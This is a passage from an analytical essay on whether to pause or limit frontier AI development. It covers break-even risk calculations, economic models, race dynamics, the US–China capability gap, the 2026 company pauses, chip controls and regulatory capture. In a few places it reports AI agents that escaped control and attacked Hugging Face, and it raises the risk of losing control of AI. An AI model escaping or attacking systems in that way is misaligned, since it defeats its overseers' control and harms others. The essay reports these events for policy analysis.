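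AI's effects on productivity have often been disappointing. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 experienced developers were 19% slower with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR said in early 2026 that newer tools had probably made developers faster, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably because many developers refused to do tasks without AI. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, covered 25,000 Danish workers. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found no measurable effect on pay or recorded hours.

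Forecasts of AI's benefits differ widely. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by no more than about 0.7% in total over a decade. Amodei was describing systems that did not yet exist, while Acemoglu extrapolated from tasks that AI could already help with. Models have improved greatly since then, which is a reason not to treat Acemoglu's figure as a ceiling. That improvement does not confirm Amodei's forecast, because better models still have to produce treatments that work in patients.

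### A break-even calculation

Suppose D people die each year, N people are alive, and advanced AI would prevent a share f of deaths once its treatments were in general use. A year's delay then costs D × f lives. If the delay lowers the chance of human extinction by Δp, it saves N × Δp lives on average. For people now alive, the delay is worth it when:

Δp > D × f / N

Bostrom's daily figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year, out of about 8.2 billion people alive. If AI would prevent all of these deaths (f = 1), a year's delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If AI would prevent a tenth of them (f = 0.1), the delay has to cut the risk by about 0.08 points.

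Whether a delay could achieve this depends partly on how large the risk is to begin with. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk at 0.38%. On that estimate, a year's delay would not be worth it at f = 1 even if it removed the whole risk, and at f = 0.1 it would have to remove a fifth of the risk. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. On that estimate, a year's delay would have to remove 15% of the risk at f = 1 and 1.5% at f = 0.1.

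A low f is justified only if something other than AI sets the pace of progress. If clinical trials and hospital budgets are the bottleneck, models that arrive a year late might delay a cure by just a few months. The years that new treatments take to reach patients don't justify a low f by themselves. If everything happens a year later, the world eventually loses one full year of the final benefit, no matter when that benefit would have arrived.

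The calculation also counts every death equally. Most people who die in a given year are old, whereas extinction would kill the young too. If each person saved by AI lived ten more years, and extinction took an average of 40 years from everyone, the threshold at f = 1 would fall from 0.76 to 0.19 points. But if AI could reverse ageing, an 80-year-old would have as much to lose as a child, and the threshold would return to 0.76.

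The formula leaves out other benefits that delay would postpone. Better medicine would relieve illness as well as prevent death, economic growth would reduce poverty, and AI might help prevent other disasters, such as pandemics. It also leaves out harm from AI that falls short of extinction and the interests of future generations, both of which favor delay. Finally, it assumes that delay lowers the risk, which may be false if a less careful developer uses the time to catch up.

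### How much risk is economic growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much danger a society should accept to become richer. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g each year but has a yearly chance δ of killing everyone. Society chooses to run the AI for T years, and its chance of surviving that long is e^(−δT).

The model also needs a value for being alive. Americans' choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year, so Jones sets this value, v, at 6. He then has to decide how much extra consumption improves a life. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and society should choose T to maximise:

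e^(−δT) × (v + gT)

The first part is the chance that people survive and the second is how good their lives are if they do. One more year of AI adds g to the second part, but puts everything people have by then, v + gT, at a risk of δ. Society should therefore stop when g = δ(v + gT), which gives:

T = 1/δ − v/g

With δ at 1% and g at 10%, T is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Survivors are 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If δ is 2%, the formula gives minus ten years, so society should never switch the technology on. Using it for some time makes sense only if δ is below g/v, about 1.7% a year. Expert estimates of the danger differ by far more than the gap between 1% and 2%, and Jones describes both values as "completely made up".

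Few people would accept a one-in-three chance of death, even to become 55 times richer. Logarithmic utility favors that gamble because it puts no limit on how good a life money can buy. Economists often assume instead that the value of extra money falls faster, as measured by γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is above 1, there is a ceiling on how good a year of life can be, however rich people become. At γ = 2 and δ = 1%, society should run AI for only 4.5 years and accept a 4% risk. At γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%.

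The answer changes again if people live longer. In a second model, Jones assumes that adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and calculates the highest risk worth accepting. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate | AI makes consumption unlimited at once |
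|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

At γ = 2, unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, while halving the death rate raises it to 29%. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and in the model the value of additional years has no ceiling, unlike the value of additional money. An argument against limits is therefore much stronger if it rests on medicine than on economic growth.

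However, Jones's 29% is the risk worth accepting if the only alternative is to do without AI forever. He notes that safety research may reduce the danger, and that waiting until it does may be best. Someone could accept his figure and still support a two-year pause, if two years of research would cut the risk from 25% to 15%. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses. The first results contained a programming error, and a correction in August 2025 reported that pausing for some time is best in some cases.

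Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the risk they should accept. Poor people also have more reason than rich people to accept the risk, because they gain more from each extra dollar.

### Existing people and future generations

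Bostrom has calculated the cost of delay in two papers, 23 years apart, with very different results. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered everyone who might ever live. He estimated that if humanity could settle the surrounding group of galaxies, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay people could cause would last years or decades. If humanity's future might last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, or ten million years. Bostrom wrote that it would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

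In 2026 he counted only people who are alive now. They can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Suppose that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone at once, the launch lengthens the average life when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

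This is true for any x below about 97%. That threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%.

Bostrom had already written in the 2003 paper that someone who cares mainly about existing people should give weight to speed, since those people have to survive long enough to benefit. The 2026 paper is therefore not simply a change of mind. It leaves future generations for later work, and in a note to its online version he stresses that other important factors would affect an overall verdict.

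The 97% figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it doesn't show that a 90% risk would be acceptable. If people can also wait while researchers make the system safer, Bostrom finds that waiting is often best, though usually for less than ten years. Rapid safety progress favours a short wait because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow progress also favours launching early, since people would die while waiting for little improvement. The longest waits are best when progress falls between these extremes. If the danger is extreme and research can do almost nothing about it, the best choice is never to launch.

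Other assumptions move the launch date earlier or later. People have less reason to rush towards a very long life if they value the next decade more than the distant future, or if they would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying today. A great improvement in quality of life would favour an earlier launch. The old, the sick and the poor also have more reason to want an early launch than healthy young people in rich countries, so any single date sacrifices somebody's interests.

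Bostrom's preferred strategy is to develop the technology quickly and then pause before full deployment, usually for a few months to a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers could experiment on the actual system. His reasoning favours something like Amodei's proposal, in which a company waits before using a much stronger model to build the next one, and counts against a low cap that stops development years earlier.

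The strategy requires companies or governments to stop when the technology is most valuable to them. It also treats launching as a separate step from building. But a pause before release would be too late if an unreleased system could already escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

A simplification in Bostrom's timing model makes delay look more harmful than it is. The model turns a remaining life expectancy of 40 years into a constant yearly death rate of one in 40, or 2.5%. The true rate for the world is about 0.76%, because so many people are young. For a delay of a year or two, the model therefore counts more than three times as many deaths as would occur.

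The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version expected people to quote it loosely in favour of speed, although the calculation assumes away "almost all moral and practical problems". Bostrom partly guards against this by listing ways a pause could go wrong and refusing to draw a policy conclusion. The paper establishes that people who care only about those now alive cannot dismiss the harm from delay as trivial, but they cannot work out from it how long to wait, because nobody knows the initial risk or how quickly research would reduce it.

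### Could faster growth be safer?

The calculations so far assume that going faster is more dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner dispute this, arguing that faster technological progress usually lowers the total chance of a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, now runs an investment fund focused on AI.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from the fact that the world is already dangerous. Suppose the current stage of technology carries a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year, and better technology will end the danger in 20 years. The total risk is then about 9.5%. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last ten years and the total risk would be about 4.9%. If progress stopped, the 0.5% yearly risk would continue indefinitely, and a catastrophe would eventually become almost certain. They prove more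 generally that when the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology, moving through every level faster either lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged.

Some researchers argue that people spend more on safety as they get richer. A poor society may accept a dangerous technology because it badly needs the income, while a rich one gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose. The danger could therefore follow what economists call a Kuznets curve, rising at first and later falling, as some kinds of pollution have done. Faster growth would then bring the safer period sooner.

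Aschenbrenner proposed an earlier version of the model in 2020. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that it made consumption the source of the danger, when the worst risks probably come from technology itself. In the 2024 model, new technology raises the danger directly, and the two economists believe this answers his objection. The danger still falls only if a government responds sensibly. Wealth only makes people willing to pay for safety, and for AI the spending would have to produce a way to control the systems.

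The argument applies only to danger that builds up with time, which economists call state risk. Developing a new AI system may instead carry a danger of its own, called transition risk. If training a superintelligence carries a one-time risk of catastrophe, doing it sooner does not reduce that risk, but waiting might if people used the time to make it safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that faster progress could raise or lower transition risk.

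Their general result also holds only if every relevant technology speeds up together. In their example, safety tools improve at a fixed pace while dangerous technology accelerates, and the total risk can become so large that catastrophe is certain. Supporters of limits describe AI in much the same way, with capabilities advancing faster than methods of control. They want to slow one technology while research on vaccines and AI safety continues. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly argues that if transformative AI could arrive soon, a few years in which protective technologies advance faster than dangerous ones might be quite valuable.

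In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude more cautiously that the rate of technological growth with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". There is no trade-off between prosperity and safety below that rate, but there may be one above it. Their work is a strong argument against stopping technological progress in general, but it applies much less to a pause on the largest AI models, which would leave most of the economy free to grow.

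### How much risk must a year of delay remove?

Most of the disagreement is about whose lives count and what AI would do for them. The table shows how much one year of delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction to be justified. The third row uses a simplified version of Bostrom's timing model, without discounting, for a system that initially carries a 20% risk. During a year's delay, 2.5% of people would lose their 80% chance of a very long life, so the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points. The last row follows from his statement that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

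| Who counts, and what AI offers | Cut needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People now alive, if AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.08 |
| People now alive, if AI prevents all deaths | 0.76 |
| People now alive, in Bostrom's 2026 model at a 20% initial risk | about 2 |
| Everyone who might ever live, in Bostrom's 2003 paper | 0.0000001 |

Someone who gives future generations even a small part of the weight they have in the 2003 paper will accept a long delay for a tiny gain in safety. The thresholds for people now alive are low too, so the case for delay doesn't depend only on how much future generations count. If the danger is near 10%, as some researchers at the leading companies believe, a year of useful safety work could plausibly pass all of the thresholds. If the danger is below 1%, that work could probably pass only the first and the last.

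No one has measured how much risk a year of safety work removes. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built a model around this unknown number. Gan's scenario uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which put the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development went at full speed. The hypothetical laboratory first devotes all its chips to safety research, then follows its original development path up to a year late. Its stock of chips has grown by then, so it needs a smaller share of them for development and can use the rest for safety.

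In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8% with a year's delay. That 67-point drop would be far above every threshold in the table, but it depends on the assumed productivity of safety research as well as the assumed danger. Gan calculates that if safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could both hold the monthly risk near 1% and limit the delay to a year.

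Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI over five years, including all of it in the first two, while the laboratory worked on safety. If regulators could be confident that safety research was as productive as the scenario assumes, a plan with 7.5 months of safety work at the start would reduce the loss to 4.1%. In the model, better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce how much customers lose under a limit. Gan does not convert these losses into lives, so the model cannot show whether the trade is worthwhile.

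### What people could still use during a pause

Gan's customers lose service because the laboratory moves its chips to safety research. Under one option from the AI Futures Project, a laboratory would instead pause work on better models and use all its chips to serve customers, who would get more computing power than before. But the laboratory would give up the safety research, so work done elsewhere would have to justify the delay.

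A pause on frontier training would leave hospitals, laboratories and businesses with the models they already have, which most have barely begun to use. The Danish workers who saved 3% of their time could save more with existing models if employers trained staff better and reorganised jobs. Breast screening could also improve without new models, since most of the world's clinics do not use the software tested in the Swedish trial.

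Much scientific AI is also small by frontier standards. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins, took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, according to Epoch AI. Even under the MIRI draft, the strictest proposal for a cap, anyone could train a model of that size without permission. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs new proteins, took slightly more than 10²⁴ operations and would need one of the draft's exemptions. A cap at 10²⁵ operations would allow both models.

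Some limits would affect existing models. A ban on building data centres could make AI services scarcer and more expensive as demand grew. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 cut off every customer for 18 days. Even a limit on training alone could reduce investment in the data centres that serve users, because investors expect to profit from future models.

The most ambitious benefits probably depend on new frontier models. Nobody has shown that today's systems could design a treatment that reverses ageing, and a system that could do so might also be able to escape control. In the break-even calculation, f should therefore include only the deaths that the delayed models would prevent and that the permitted models (existing or specialised ones) could not. If AI of all kinds could eventually prevent half of all deaths, and the permitted models could prevent a fifth, f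 would be 0.3. To break even, a year's delay would then need to cut extinction risk by about 0.23 percentage points.

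## Does restraint by some only help others catch up?

A delay makes people safer only if nobody else uses the time to build the same system less carefully. The Sanders–Casar bill would bind developers in the United States, and a company's voluntary pause binds only that company. Critics conclude that restraint gives the lead to whoever cares least about safety. The pauses of 2026 were too short to do that, but a long pause by American companies alone could eliminate their lead over China.

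### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. Hostility between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

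Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

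With two teams and both µ and e set at 1, each team chooses a safety level (s) of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the two teams were half as hostile (e = 0.5), both would choose complete safety (s = 1).

Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, if every team can see every other team's capability, the leader lowers its safety until the runner-up has no reason to compete. The leader's safety then equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so it takes more risk when its lead is narrow. At e = 1, where a team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, the average risk of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. This is an argument against publishing every company's progress, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

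The paper does not analyze what happens if only one team decides to be careful, but its assumptions give an answer. If team A commits to complete safety and team B knows it, B can win while skipping fewer precautions. B's expected payoff is s × (1 − s²/2), where s is B's safety level and 1 is complete safety. This payoff is highest when s is about 0.82.

| Two teams, µ = e = 1 | Risk of disaster | A's payoff | B's payoff |
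|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A is fully careful, but B doesn't know | 44% | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| A is fully careful, and B knows | 12% | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Both are fully careful | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this case A's restraint helps everyone, including A, but most of the benefit depends on B knowing about it. If B takes no precautions regardless of what A does, however, A's move from half to complete safety raises the risk from 94% to 100%, because A can no longer win.

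The model contains no data, so its percentages only illustrate how the forces work. In it, one team wins everything and every precaution slows development, whereas real companies release one AI model after another and some safety work also improves the product. Its teams are also equally hostile and cannot copy each other, although copying matters a great deal in the real race.

### How far apart are the developers?

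The leading American laboratories are close in capability, and the lead can change quickly. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record from OpenAI on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took it back 16 days later. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

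Measurements of the wider gaps broadly agree with him. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. Other measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute compared the two groups on 70 tests of specific hacking skills. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he quotes the institute directly.

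| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| The same, on hacking skills, 2025 (AI Security Institute) | 6 to 10 months |
| The same, on hacking skills, mid-2026 (AI Security Institute) | 4 to 7 months |

Whether the followers are catching up depends on what is measured. The institute found that the gap in hacking skills had narrowed, though it was somewhat wider on long, realistic attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. The gap in general ability had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

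A few analysts think China's lag behind the US has almost disappeared. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute think tank argued that China had caught up after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI outscored Kimi K3 on one leading index. But release dates can make the gap look smaller than it is. A reply in the forum thread *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* points out that Anthropic was already using its Mythos model internally in February 2026, months before customers could. Chinese developers may release their models much sooner after finishing them.

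Six weeks is about a fifth of the seven-month average gap. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year at the frontier, so six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, while the uncertainty range for Gemini 2.5 Pro's score spans almost five. A company could lose first place among American laboratories because of such a delay, but the delay would hardly show up in a comparison with China. A six-month pause by all American companies would erase most of the gap, and a one-year pause would exceed it.

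That assumes Chinese developers would keep up their pace with nobody ahead of them. Followers save effort by learning from the leader, sometimes without permission. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation. If American companies stopped releasing better models, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when measured by whether China would push the frontier much further by itself. Nobody has tested whether Chinese progress would slow, because American companies have never stopped for long enough.

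### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. The July break-in forced at least part of this restraint. But OpenAI kept selling and launching models. It unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Anthropic.

Anthropic's delay was more deliberate. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, and Amodei said no security incident had prompted this. He wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, and said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and restricted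 one model's internal use while testing continued. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research that makes later models more capable.

Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Amodei wrote in a footnote that they would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Anthropic also announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the month pre-training had been due to start.

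Rivals released new models in the same period. Freedom Bunker counts four versions of Google's Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Anthropic first mentioned its delay on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, so rivals must have trained these models before they could have known about it. The launches therefore do not show that rivals exploited the delay. Any response would appear in models trained in 2027.

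Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause had happened. Nobody outside saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The author still believes the company changed its schedule, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's situation is close to the row of the race model in which B doesn't know that A is being careful, where restraint achieves little. The same six-week pause would be far more useful if outside evaluators confirmed the dates.

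The commercial cost is also uncertain. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Yet Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day he published the essay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how the delay affected the company's value. Amodei has said that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. If he is right, withholding a finished model can set a company back more than starting the next one late, but outsiders have no evidence for this beyond his own statement.

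Six weeks spent preventing theft could preserve more of Anthropic's lead than the delay uses up, because a thief who copied a model's parameters would gain in a day what took Anthropic months to develop.

Amodei also argues that restraint can spread. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company shows that a safety practice is workable, and rivals adopt it to avoid losing staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. In September, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, which is some evidence that practices spread. But evaluators take little time away from development, so this is weaker evidence about whether rivals would copy a real slowdown. Thezvi adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages the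 others to race too.

### Slowing a rival by limiting its chips

A government can try to protect its lead by limiting a rival. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has required licences to sell China advanced chipmaking machines and AI chips above certain performance levels. It has revised the limits several times. In January 2026, it began considering sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of refusing them by default.

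These controls have probably kept Chinese training runs small, but Chinese models have not fallen far behind. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model scored 145 on the index in November 2025. Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, scored 147 four months earlier with about 120 times as many operations. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Moonshot could learn from methods that others had already discovered. Still, the comparison suggests that a shortage of chips does not cause a proportional lag in capability.

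Supporters of the export controls reply that Chinese developers would be further ahead without them. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued in early 2025 that cheap, capable Chinese models did not weaken the case for the controls. He told ChinaTalk, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. A Chinese company that matched an American model several months later for less money was therefore roughly following that trend. Nobody can observe what those companies would have built with unlimited chips. The controls may also have a larger effect in future, since a laboratory that relies on AI agents for research needs chips to run them as well as to train them.

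In the same interview, Amodei proposed using the controls to keep a two-year lead over China and using part of that time for safeguards, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. He feared that neither country would slow down if they were level. The race model partly supports this, because a leader with a comfortable lead can take more precautions. By November 2026, however, he put the lead at no more than a year in most cases, so the two-year buffer he hoped for does not exist. He now supports three bills to tighten the controls.

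Anthropic has a commercial interest in the restrictions it wants, since they would limit supplies to its competitors. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of "infallible faith in a set of unquestioned beliefs" about the rivalry.

Chip controls could help negotiations because Washington could offer to relax them if China accepted inspections, and a lead would make an American slowdown less frightening at home. But the controls could also make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that after Amodei's September essay, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called his plan an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". In the model, this amounts to a higher e, which makes both sides take more risks. Controls also push China to make its own chips, which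 foreign inspectors would find harder to count.

### Would progress jump after a pause?

Another objection applies even if everyone stops together. During a pause on large training runs, chips and better methods would accumulate. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. When the pause ended, a single model would combine several steps of progress, and people would have less chance to study each step and correct mistakes.

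The size of the jump depends on what the pause stops. Effective compute is the number of operations a developer can perform, adjusted for how efficiently it uses them. Let G be the factor by which this would have grown during the pause, and J the factor by which it grows anyway. The share of the lost time that developers recover at the end is:

ln(J) / ln(G)

With the figures used earlier (a threefold gain in efficiency and twice the chips in a year), G is 6. If a one-year pause affects neither, J is also 6, and the developer recovers the whole year as soon as it finishes its first new run. If the pause slows efficiency gains to a factor of 2 and chip growth to 1.5, J is 3. The developer recovers about 61% of the year, and almost five months of the delay remain.

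A pause would probably slow both chip investment and research to some extent. Investors would have less reason to pay for chips that nobody is allowed to use for training, and researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work at scale. However, companies could still use their chips to serve customers, and their current models could keep searching for better methods. As AI does more of the research, a pause that covers only training will leave a larger overhang than it would have in 2023.

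Governments could also avoid a sudden restart by raising a limit on the size of training runs in small steps. Developers would have their own reasons to proceed gradually, since a run many times larger than any before it may be an expensive failure. Even if capabilities jumped all at once, they would only reach the level they would have reached without the pause. That would leave people worse off only if they had less time to adapt to the new models and had not learned enough during the pause to compensate.

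The overhang objection also weakens the fear of being overtaken. If a company recovers most of its lost progress when it resumes, its rivals gain only a temporary advantage. Anthropic's footnote about smaller projects describes a modest case of this. A critic can reasonably worry about one effect or the other, but the more fully a company recovers, the less a pause sets it back.

### What "we will if they will" can solve

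Many people in the industry say they would slow down if everyone else did. Such a promise can help when developers all prefer a joint slowdown and only fear being left behind. In the race model, for example, two fully careful teams receive 0.50 each, twice what they get by racing. If team B secretly cheats, its payoff rises only to 0.54, while team A's falls by a third. The fear of being cheated is therefore a bigger obstacle than the temptation to cheat, and a reliable way to check on rivals would remove much of that fear.

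The wording of the condition matters too. Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. A condition that named a few leading companies would be easier to meet. Treaties, similarly, often take effect once a set number of countries have ratified them. The companies could also begin with a short delay, so that nobody risked much at the start, and extend it only after evaluators confirmed that everyone had complied.

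A conditional promise does not resolve disagreement over whether to stop at all. A pause that included China would address Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first, but not his other reasons for rejecting one. Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if all the relevant parties joined, and presumes that he would not. According to Xataka, Amodei said in early 2025 that the evidence of danger was not yet strong enough for two competing superpowers to agree to stop. That was before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but Trump was still arguing in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". A government or company that would rather win than see everyone stop has no reason to sign, however many others have.

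## Do limits entrench the companies and states already ahead?

A limit can help the leading developers even when everyone obeys it, because a large company can easily afford to comply with a rule that may keep a small one out. This risk is greatest with licences, low size thresholds, and treaties that leave today's largest models on the market while banning anyone from building comparable ones. It is much smaller with the American state laws now in force, whose main duties fall on a handful of very rich companies. Most of those companies have lobbied against strict limits.

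### How rules can protect the companies they restrain

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that adds a dollar to every air fare costs each passenger too little to fight over but earns a few airlines a large sum, so only the airlines organise. Stigler thought that any industry with enough political power would use it to keep out new rivals. He pointed out that the American airline regulator had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the regulator was created in 1938.

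Safety rules can unintentionally keep out smaller rivals. Suppose audits, paperwork and the staff to handle them cost $5 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million would spend half.

Waiting for a licence also costs a newcomer more. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, predicted in August 2026 that developers would have to queue for approval of their models, as drivers do at an American licensing office. He called the idea a "DMV for AI" that would become "pure regulatory capture", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). A start-up with nothing yet on sale that spends $10 million a month would lose $60 million during a six-month wait, while an established company could keep selling its previous model.

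Officials also need somebody to explain the technology, and the people best able to write a workable rule often work for the companies it would cover. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few of those companies hold most of the resources.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American policy about regulatory capture in AI. Fifteen described companies steering which problems officials discuss, thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine control of information. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Seventeen opinions can't show how common capture is, but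 they do show that a company can benefit from it either by burdening its rivals with rules or by keeping the rules weak for everyone.

### The case against fear-based rules

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". He said they were therefore spreading fear of human extinction, which had become "a weapon for lobbyists". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. If their campaigns succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI".

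The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that people who sincerely fear AI could win public support for limits that leave executives with "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". He borrowed the theory from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws closing liquor shops on Sundays. The Baptists supplied the moral argument, and the bootleggers gained customers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the theory to Amodei and describes him as both preacher and bootlegger.

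These critics have interests of their own, which is a reason to check their argument but not to ignore it. Meta was giving its models away when LeCun spoke, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI, competes for customers with the American companies he accused in June 2026 of wanting regulation to "solidify monopolies", according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026).

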